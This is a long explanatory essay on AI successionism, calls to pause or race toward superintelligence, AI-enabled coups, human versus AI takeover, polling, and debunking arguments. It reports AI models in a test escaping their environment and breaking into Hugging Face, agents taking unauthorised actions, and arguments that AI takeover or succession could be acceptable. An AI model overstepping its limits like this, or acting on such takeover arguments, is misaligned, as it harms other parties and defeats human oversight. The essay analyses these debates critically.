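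According to Kulveit, arguments for AI succession draw on ideas that already exist. If humans are cruel apes who have ruined the planet, their replacement is less sad. If AI systems are our children, or the next group to deserve civil rights, helping them is noble. If succession is a law of history, nobody is to blame for it. Kulveit also finds an older admiration for strength and conquest. His example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which paraphrases Filippo Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

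Kulveit predicts that ideologies of this kind will spread, though he doesn't claim to know which combination of ideas will win. He expects the pressure to adopt them to grow as AGI gets closer, and to be strongest among people with social ties to those building it. Chatbots may add to this pressure. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can lead its users to protect it, while companies train their own products to seem harmless. He therefore expects ideas about AI consciousness and rights to have an extra advantage.

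If a survey did find more successionists near the AI companies, this would fit Kulveit's theory but not be strong evidence for it. Those people also know more about AI and have spent longer thinking about its future, and some may have chosen the work because they already liked the idea of succession. A better test would measure how much discomfort people feel about AI, then check whether the most uncomfortable are more likely to become successionists and whether they feel better afterwards.

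### What Kulveit's readers objected to

Several readers thought Kulveit's explanation did not fit most successionists. One suspected that most of them trust progress so completely that they never feel the fear or sadness. Another said that only a small minority both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous. That objection applies only to the first tension, since anyone can dread becoming obsolete.

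A more basic complaint was that Kulveit assumed successionism was false. He had promised to explain why the view spreads whether or not it is true, but one reader pointed out that his explanation hardly allows for people who became successionists by thinking carefully about value and consciousness. Kulveit answered that these subjects are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. If he is right about the difficulty, his own confidence that successionism is false also needs some defence.

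Richard Ngo objected that Kulveit was explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk. He called this kind of explanation a new weapon for the AI safety side. Other readers offered similar explanations for belief in AI risk. One mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of its appeal is the feeling of having a secret, important insight. Another wondered whether near-certainty of doom might be comforting, because further bad news hurts less and no one person's failure makes much difference.

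Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about belief in doom. He also said that describing how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. That makes such descriptions useful in an argument, but if one weakened successionism, this would not be evidence that successionism is false.

### A faith and a new humanism

Samuel sees a religious side to the movement. Verdon has called e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence, and Faggella's talk of a flame also sounds religious. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about a wider "revolt against humanity" shared by radical environmentalists and technologists. Kirsch calls this revolt a spiritual development of the first order.

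*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a pattern in many Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world. A corrupt world receives a prophecy, goes through terrible trials and is nearly destroyed, and then a saviour intervenes and paradise follows. Successionism fits parts of this pattern well, with humanity as the corrupt world. But Thelot's main example is the fear that AI will destroy everyone. In that story, the researchers who make AI safe are the saviour. Having religious roots therefore does not distinguish successionists from the people who fear them most.

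Samuel thinks the successionists are right to ask what humanity should become, and that humanists have avoided the question. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* urges people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this kind of answer to mean that people may use technology to cure disease but not to change the species. She finds it inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed people's diets, which reshaped their jaws. She wants a new humanism that offers a way to decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse, now that brain implants and gene editing may make many more possible.

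Successionists can reply that if humanity has no fixed nature, it is harder to say what people would lose by gradually changing into something like a machine. Samuel could answer that a change people choose for themselves is different from one that a company imposes on them. But human jaws became smaller without anyone choosing it, and she doesn't seem to object to that change.

Kulveit also wants better "pro-human ideologies". He warns against any that depend on claiming that AI will remain incapable or that it could never matter morally, because he expects advances in AI to undermine both claims.

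### How many successionists are there?

Samuel says that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, as did people from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. But their attendance doesn't show that they support successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that successionism lacks mass support. Some attendees hoped to enhance humans or merge them with AI, and did not call themselves successionists.

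The evidence about famous supporters is also thin. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Many people who use the label may only want technology to advance faster. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on an essay about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the industry. The article describes some of these people as fairly relaxed about AI wiping out humankind, which is disturbing but is not the hope described in the headline.

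People in online arguments sometimes say that 5–10% of AI developers would accept AI replacing humanity, but a repeated figure is not survey evidence. The true share could be higher, because the view is taboo. Samuel could attend the event only if she agreed not to name anyone except the keynote speakers. A useful survey would have to be anonymous and ask separately about wise machines making most decisions one day and about humans dying out, since many people might accept the first and be appalled by the second.

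## How does the wish for control support both building and stopping advanced AI?

Successionists can be keen to build advanced AI because they don't mind humans losing control of the future, but many other people who build it do mind. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a way to slow down the work they were doing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the signers, Geoff Penington of OpenAI. He says he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

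The wish for control can make the same person want both to build advanced AI and to stop it. People may want to stop because they could lose the control they have, and to build because AI could give them power over disease and poverty or because a rival could build it first. People who make these arguments all talk about what "we" control, but they don't all mean the same people by "we".

### Control by restraint

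The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 with more than 31,000 signatures, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They meant that humanity could lose its power to get what it wants, though they also complained that nobody could reliably control the AI systems.

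The question assumes that "we" control civilisation now. This is true if it means only that human choices largely determine what happens. But the signatories immediately added that such decisions must not go to "unelected tech leaders", who are also human. So the "we" who should decide is narrower than humanity. It seems to be a public that acts through elected governments, although some of the governments that would have to impose the moratorium are also unelected.

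The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 demands a prohibition that would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collects comments from some of its supporters. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wants to ensure that "we control technology and it does not control us". The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

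Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. "We did", he said, "and they think it's unacceptable." But the institute had polled 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence do not say whose support would be enough to lift the prohibition, so it is unclear whether "the public" would have agreed if Americans came to support superintelligence and Indians did not.

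The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is milder than either of these. Its 1,224 signatories warn that progress could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) describes their language as careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks trying to set the pace could do more harm than good, but he signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

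The employees say that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each value a shared slowdown at 3, a shared race at 1, racing while the other slows down at 4, and slowing down while the other races at 0. Each company does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down.

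People make every decision in such a race, yet nobody controls the pace. In Chin and colleagues' terms, no available system can reliably achieve the goal of slowing down, and the employees are asking for one. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the 70 comments that signatories had left by 28 July. One signatory, Ullas Gargi of Meta, takes the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model. But scientists could measure the ozone layer, and another signatory, Lauren Deason, wants much more clarity about what pacing AI means.

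Nate Soares thinks the employees were too gentle. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would work against a self-improving superintelligence.

The employees presumably mean everyone's ability when they write "our ability", but only a few thousand specialists can now do much to understand or control these systems, and many of them work for the companies in the race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter and later wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra,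 its most capable model yet.

### Control by building

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen treats the wish for control as a reason to build AI faster. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he counts "our control over nature" as part of humanity's birthright. He expects AI to help prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He thinks AI and cheap energy together could make almost everything abundant, so that 50 billion people or more could live well. He says people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

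This appeal is stronger than the manifesto's critics may want to admit. Someone who dies of an infection at thirty has lost more control over her future than someone whose government consults a computer. A cure gives people more control, as Chin and colleagues define it.

Andreessen bases his "always" on the history of technology. "We are the apex predator", he writes; "the lightning works for us." But lightning, like the nuclear contamination in Carlsmith's comparison, has no goals, so people's success in mastering it is weak evidence that they will master machines that can plan.

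In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on a set of hacking exercises. According to The Decoder, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after concluding that it might have the solutions. The models were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company.

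The manifesto's "we" also changes meaning, referring sometimes to the human species, sometimes to technologists, and sometimes to anyone who buys and sells. Andreessen believes central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so he wants markets to guide technology. In a market, people set their own goals and nobody sets one for the whole. Andreessen calls the result the "techno-capital machine" and wants it to spiral upwards forever. It is odd to call people the masters of a process he values chiefly because no one directs it. He also accepts that machines take some decisions away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with wealth more than makes up for this.

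He expects everyone to share in that wealth. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better than you at everything gains by buying some things from you, because their own time is limited. He says this guarantees high employment however good technology becomes, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI system can do a clerk's daily work for $2, employers don't have much reason to pay the clerk more than that. The proceeds would then go to the machines' owners, and the clerk would get a share only if the owners or the government provided one.

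Andreessen also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder. We can test this with some rough arithmetic:

- About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would cost 30 million lives.
- About 8 billion people are alive. If a year's delay reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average.
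- The two are equal when the delay reduces the chance by just under 0.4 percentage points.

A slowdown could therefore lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on how much safer it made AI. Andreessen doesn't make this comparison, because he lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas that have demoralised society.

Many people who want restraint share Andreessen's hopes. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, wants people to develop AI tools for curing diseases rapidly, and thinks this doesn't require superintelligence. If Moore is right, people can have most of the control over nature that Andreessen wants without risking their control over machines. If some diseases turn out to be too hard to cure with limited tools, restraint will do harm, mostly to people who are ill.

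### Control by winning

Andreessen also favors haste because he thinks technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Many people who worry about AI accept a version of this argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who says companies in democracies must have better models than those in China "if we want to prevail". It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential series of essays on the race to superintelligence. He thinks whoever controls superintelligence "will quite possibly have enough power to seize control" from every military that lacks it.

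Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect something like Good's intelligence explosion, in which the leading country's systems would improve fastest and even a small lead would grow. That country could use its lead to invent new weapons and defences, disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stop their AI programmes permanently. If the winner were a dictatorship, AI surveillance might support what Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors call "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

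The fear is reasonable, but the argument for racing also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence would escape everyone's control. Aguirre takes the second view in the study *Control Inversion*, which his institute introduces by claiming that such AI "would absorb power, not grant it".

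Even someone who thinks control is possible should ask how much racing reduces the chance of it. Suppose that if two rival countries proceed carefully, each has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and the builder has an 80% chance of controlling it. If our country races, its chance of being first rises to 70%, but haste on both sides reduces the chance of control to 50%. With these invented numbers, the possible outcomes are:

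| Outcome | Both careful | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Our country is first and controls the AI | 40% | 35% |
| The rival is first and controls the AI | 40% | 15% |
| Nobody controls the AI | 20% | 50% |

Racing makes our country slightly less likely to end up in control, and mainly replaces control by the rival with control by nobody. A government might still prefer this if it thought the rival's rule would be as bad as an AI takeover. If haste reduced the chance of controlling the AI only to 70%, our country's own chance of ending up in control would rise to 49%, and racing would look much better. So the case for racing depends on how safe a hurried superintelligence would be, which Andreessen and the people who want to slow down also disagree about.

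In this argument "we" usually means the United States or the democracies. Two signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* mean different things by it. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to "maintain its edge" and not to slow down while its competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google wants Americans to work with China "to ensure the future remains human". For Thiessen, a future that Chinese and American people shaped together would be a success.

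Some supporters of the race to build advanced AI want the winner to treat its rivals generously. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer its adversaries a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs, provided that they accept limits on AI. But after it won, nobody could make the United States keep its promise. Like the horse in Pettit's example, whose freedom depends on its rider, the adversaries would be free only for as long as the United States chose.

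### Whose control?

The race argument also assumes that a country's citizens would share in its victory. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought studies how that assumption could fail. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

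Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A president could replace officials and soldiers, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to him. A company could build hidden loyalties into the systems it sells to an army. Or a few people could keep to themselves the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common when people could get away with them. Like Duvenaud, he expects AI to remove a country's need for empowered citizens.

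In all of these cases the AI does exactly what somebody wants. Such a coup would become easier as engineers got better at making AI obedient. This is a modern form of Lewis's point about power over nature.

Restraining AI can also concentrate power. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the employees' letter although he thinks many proposals for a pause would leave a few in control of AI. He wants to prepare early so that people can design rules that "don't let one actor own the future". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules for public models would only push the most advanced AI into private systems, where a few people could use it without outside scrutiny. Even Daniel Faggella, who would like worthy machines to succeed humanity one day, supports the letter. He sees it as a middle way between international tyranny and releasing AI that no one can control.

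In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) questions whether a human dictator with obedient machines would be better than a machine that took power for itself, though many people would probably choose the human. In what he calls a rough research note, he argues that future AI systems may well live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, because people fall far short of those standards and today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people are. He concedes that future systems could be less nice, because developers will train them more for economic work and relatively less for being helpful, honest and harmless.

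A comparison of human and AI takeover has to consider the people and machines that would actually seize power. People who tried to take over the world would probably be unusually ambitious and ruthless. A machine that took over against its makers' wishes would be one whose training had gone wrong, so the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of how it would behave. It might have aims that no human would recognise as worthwhile. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that several people on the forum had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

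One reply to Davidson is that human tyranny can end, because tyrants grow old, their heirs quarrel, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. A misaligned AI might not die or come into conflict with itself, and might leave nobody alive to rebel. This is a good argument about past tyrannies, but advanced AI could remove most of the weaknesses that ended them. A dictator could replace soldiers with obedient machines that wouldn't refuse to fire. If AI could prevent death, as Andreessen's supporters might hope, the dictator might be the first to benefit. Or he could instruct his machines to carry out his wishes after he died.

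The reply still has some merit, because a human ruler can change his mind and will probably want some other people around. But a cruel ruler may also want his enemies to suffer, whereas an indifferent machine would gain nothing from that. Human takeover is probably the lesser evil in most cases, which is a reason to fear AI takeover more but doesn't make human takeover acceptable.

### What does the public want?

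Most of the available polling is from the United States, and the most relevant poll is by the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the call for a prohibition. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults after giving them short descriptions of expert‑level and superhuman AI, and also cites other pollsters' results. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down one answer in more detail, as shown in the first two rows below.

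| Poll of US adults | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Same poll | Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Same poll | Develop it "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
| Same poll | Support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
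| YouGov, March 2025 | Concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies | 74% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| Pew, April 2025 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% |

Public statements about the poll have obscured some of these differences. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible. Nearly a third of those surveyed wanted neither the fastest possible development nor a halt until superhuman AI was safe. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, although almost half of them had said that nobody should ever develop it.

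Those who said "never" could have asked for proof of control instead. Some may doubt that such proof is possible. Others may object to superhuman AI even if it is safe, perhaps to preserve human status or self-government.

YouGov's results suggest that Americans worry more about other people controlling AI than about extinction. Twice as many worried about the power of technology companies as about human extinction. But they don't seem to want to make the decisions themselves. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a close second.

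The wording of a question affects the answer. In 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI, depending on the wording. When other researchers told people that technology leaders disagreed about a pause, estimated support was 51%. The institute's question about superhuman AI also combines safety with control, so its results don't show how many people would accept a safe AI that nobody controlled.

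## Does exposing a motive weaken an argument?

People who disagree about advanced AI often explain why their opponents hold their views instead of answering those views. Hanson attributes much of the fear of AI to prejudice, Kulveit attributes successionism to a need for comfort, and some critics of robot stories trace the fear to slave owners' dread of revolt. Even if these explanations are correct, AI could still be dangerous or deserve to inherit the future.

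Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origins. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry emphasized this when Western countries considered similar bans. But overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

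### Ezekiel Bulver's discovery

C. S. Lewis invented the name Bulverism for a common form of this mistake, in which someone assumes that their opponents are wrong and explains how they came to be so silly, instead of refuting them. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells his story of Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy who overhears his parents arguing. His father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that he need never refute anybody.

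FEE, a free-market foundation, recounts Lewis's own examples of a Freudian who says that people admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother-complex, and a Marxist who says that people value economic freedom because of their class. Lewis compared testing a belief to checking a sum. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he says that the only way to find out whether the answer is right is to work through the sum yourself. If it is wrong, you may then ask why the other person got it wrong.

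Writers on AI often explain why people hold a view without first showing that it is wrong. An introduction to *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in The Batch, asks why well-informed people "worry about unrealistic dangers". Anyone who accepts the question has already agreed that the dangers are unrealistic. Readers of Kulveit's essay on successionism complained that it, too, assumed the view it was explaining was wrong.

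Lewis's advice is easiest to follow when we can check a claim ourselves, for example by measuring a triangle. But nobody can yet examine a superintelligence, and few people can check the technical claims in this debate. Most people have to rely partly on others' judgement, so they need to know how good that judgement is. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Genetic Fallacy* with the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't follow all the lines of play it has searched, so if we trust its move, it is because we know what kind of process produced it.

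### When a cause undermines a belief

A debunking argument says that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its structure:

1. *Causal premise.* A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

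Someone who decides by coin toss whether to believe that a bridge is safe has no justification for the belief, even if it is true. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same pattern in disputes about colour, mathematics, free will and religion.

Boudry's best example is the Ouija board. People at a séance rest their fingers on a glass, and it spells out words by moving from letter to letter, although nobody feels they are pushing it. Psychologists attribute this to tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. This explanation accounts for the moving glass, which was the participants' only evidence of ghosts, though it doesn't prove that there are none. Smoking is different because the evidence against it would remain whatever we learned about its first opponents.

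The causal premise is hard to establish because the off-track cause has to leave no room for good reasons. Kahane imagines that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. That would explain, in a sense, how he came to believe in relativity, but it would cast no doubt on the theory. Similarly, suppose an engineer first reads about the dangers of AI because she wants to be a hero, then spends ten years studying them. Her vanity explains why she opened the first book, but to debunk what she believes now, a critic would have to show that she would have reached the same conclusion whatever she had read.

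Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a magic eight-ball, which answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. To show from a belief's origin alone that it is probably false, a critic would have to show that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right, such as a teenager's determination to disagree with his parents about everything. Klement thinks such processes are rare. If wishful thinking led someone to believe that AI is safe, their belief is no longer a reason to think so, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous either.

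A historical explanation of a fear can also mislead by citing facts we would expect even if the fear were justified. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) observes that popular predictions of a technological apocalypse appeared only once rapid technological change had become visible. It finds their closest earlier match in millenarian movements, whose members expected a sudden religious transformation of the world, and says the effects on believers were remarkably similar. But people would have started to fear powerful machines at about that time whether or not the fear was justified, just as nobody feared plane crashes before there were planes. The similar effects are also weak evidence against the fear, because a villager who expects a volcano to erupt may neglect his roof whether he is right or wrong.

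### Witnesses and arguments

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. We should give little credit to a liar's testimony, but his being a liar doesn't affect whether his argument is good. A simple calculation shows how much we should discount testimony because of a motive.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is real, and the head of an AI company then says that it is. He gains attention and investors by saying so. You estimate that he would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 70% of the time if it were not. In 100 such cases, the danger would be real in 20, and he would warn of it in 16 of those. He would also warn of it in 56 of the other 80. The danger would therefore be real in 16 of the 72 cases in which he gave the warning, or about 22%, so his warning raises your estimate by only about two percentage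 points.

The table compares him with two other witnesses, again starting from 20%. The percentages are invented.

| Witness | Sounds the alarm if the danger is real | Sounds it if the danger is not real | Chance of danger after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by sounding the alarm | 80% | 70% | 22% |
| Has little to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Loses by sounding the alarm | 30% | 5% | 60% |

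The last of the three witnesses, who has something to lose by speaking, usually keeps quiet, but he is the most convincing when he does speak. Still, people who make sacrifices for a belief can be wrong. Klement describes a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign money, and says it would be a fallacy to conclude that the position must be correct. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she is sincere, but it supports her position only if she is also well placed to know whether it is correct.

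A motive never lowers the chance of danger in these examples. The first witness's testimony leaves that chance about the same, because his motive cancels most of what the testimony would have added. Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because its makers profit from calling it dangerous overcorrects for the motive.

If the head of the company gives an argument instead of his word, we can judge it on its premises. Ngo's four claims about a second species would be equally strong if a liar had made them. But most arguments about AI contain some testimony. When Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, readers could check his reasoning but had to decide how far to trust his sense of how likely each premise was. A company's account of its own unpublished tests is also testimony, even when it is part of an argument.

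Motives can also affect which arguments people hear. A commenter on Boudry's essay imagines a question on which clever people could argue equally well for either answer, but all of them want the same one. Everyone would hear excellent arguments for that answer and none for the other. Each argument would be no worse for this, but the number of them would be little evidence that the answer was right. This is a danger if most experts on AI work for companies that build it, and the sensible response is to look for the missing arguments.

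### The same test for everyone

Fear of the alien is the motive with the most experimental evidence. Złotowski and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by robots that could disregard commands. But a machine that ignores orders may well be more dangerous than one that obeys them, so this fear could partly be a response to real danger. The fear would be mistaken if people felt it just as strongly toward a harmless machine because it was made of metal. Hanson's charge of prejudice needs evidence that people react this way, and even then it would apply only to those who had no other grounds for their fear.

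The wish to be a hero is a weaker explanation, because it could lead to almost any view and so can't explain why a person holds one rather than another. It might make an engineer believe that building AI is noble, but it could as easily make a safety researcher believe that she is saving the world from AI. The appeal of secret knowledge, which Tyler Cowen reportedly thinks draws people to the idea of AI risk, has the same weakness. Someone who thinks AI is about to kill everyone can feel that he sees what the public has missed, and so can someone who thinks all the experts are panicking over nothing.

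Ng's letter concentrates on commercial interest. He says that companies that train large models have urged governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that release their models openly. Entrepreneurs can attract investors by suggesting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Others gain publicity, present themselves as saviours or sell services that help companies comply with new rules. He has also seen people begin with mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist, partly because they felt they had to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

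This gives us reason to discount some warnings, but companies also have a motive to reassure people. They sell more if customers think their products are safe, and they face fewer rules if governments agree. Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote, so commercial interest can't explain their warnings. Ng declares his own loyalties to the AI community and to open-source software, and admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He concludes that arguments about the substance matter most.

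Several Anthropic employees said that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answered that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He addressed the employees' claim rather than asking whether such talk made their company look powerful. Newport may be wrong, but his claim is about AI, so evidence about AI can settle it.

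### A devil in their own image

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known attempt to explain the fear by the character of the people who hold it. His 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI built to pick strawberries improves itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observes that this AI grows exponentially and crushes its competitors until it has a monopoly, as every technology start-up wishes it could.

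Chiang thinks the fear of superintelligent AI is probably genuine. He considers the possibility that big technology companies spread it to distract people from their own conduct, but notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who would benefit from such a distraction, was fairly complacent about AI. He says billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", expecting a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they have stopped at nothing themselves.

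Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He is reluctant to say that even a patient is projecting, or attributing his own traits to others, unless he knows the patient very well. He has known amateur therapists to decide that a woman who thought her husband hated their children must secretly hate them herself, when the husband was in fact abusing the children. Resemblances between people's beliefs and their own circumstances are also easy to find. Alexander invents the theory that physicists believe in black holes because superstar scientists like Einstein suck up all the money in their universities. The theory fits rather well, even though black holes do exist.

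He also objects that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom at Oxford and with Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later. Earlier history strengthens this objection, because Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote his letter. Chiang's explanation may be true of some billionaires, but it can't explain the fear in general.

The resemblance may even give us a reason to worry. Alexander agrees with Chiang that companies and superintelligent machines could both pursue a narrow goal and ignore everything else people care about. Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to give AI good values when society has failed to do this for Facebook and Amazon. If we can't get a company run by people to pursue anything except market share, we should be less confident of doing better with a machine.

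Chiang does offer some arguments about AI itself. He says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could equally well describe a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in proofs, and that a truly intelligent machine would ask whether producing so many strawberries was a good idea. Bostrom would answer that a machine could understand the question perfectly and still want strawberries. This disagreement is about minds, so facts about Silicon Valley can't settle it.

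The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes a later and more plausible version of Chiang's thesis, that most fears about technology "are best understood as" fears about how capitalism will use it. This version identifies what people fear rather than a flaw in the people who fear it. It also fits YouGov's finding that more Americans worry about the power of technology companies than about extinction.

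### Evidence that does not depend on the motive

For any belief about AI, we can ask what would still support it if everyone who held it had a bad motive. The belief that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend would still have strong support, because researchers have shown this in simple experiments that anyone can repeat. In one, an agent ignored the coin it had been trained to collect.

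This support grew in 2026, when AI companies and outside evaluators disclosed several cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A company might disclose such a case partly to show how powerful its systems are, but the victim of a break-in can examine the traces it leaves. These cases show that a capable agent can choose harmful means to an ordinary end and that leading companies' precautions sometimes fail, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss this kind of behaviour as science fiction.

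These incidents show much less about the long-run future. People failed to constrain particular systems, but humanity kept its power, and the break-in at Hugging Face could have happened without any wish to rule anyone. As with the witnesses, we have to ask how likely such incidents would be if the future goes well and how likely if it goes badly. Aeroplanes crashed often in their early years, and flying still became very safe, though aeroplanes don't look for ways around their safety checks. Someone who expects early accidents with AI even in a century that ends well should change their long-run forecast only a little. They should change it more if they think that careful companies would have prevented these accidents, or that systems clever enough to evade today's precautions will also evade tomorrow's.

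Other beliefs have less evidence behind them. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so both near-certainty that it would kill everyone and confidence that it would make a worthy heir rest heavily on judgement. A wish or a fear can influence belief most when evidence is scarce, so people who hold either view have good reason to examine their own motives. Kahane says that anyone who uses a debunking argument should at least first rule out that the same or a similar influence shaped their own belief.

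### Wanting is not predicting

Kahane mentions a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable. Her love may lead her to believe that he is honest, and since she would believe it even if he were a thief, the neighbours shouldn't lend him money on her word. Her love also makes her want him to be happy. Wanting this is part of loving him, so it would be absurd to tell her she shouldn't want it because it comes from love.

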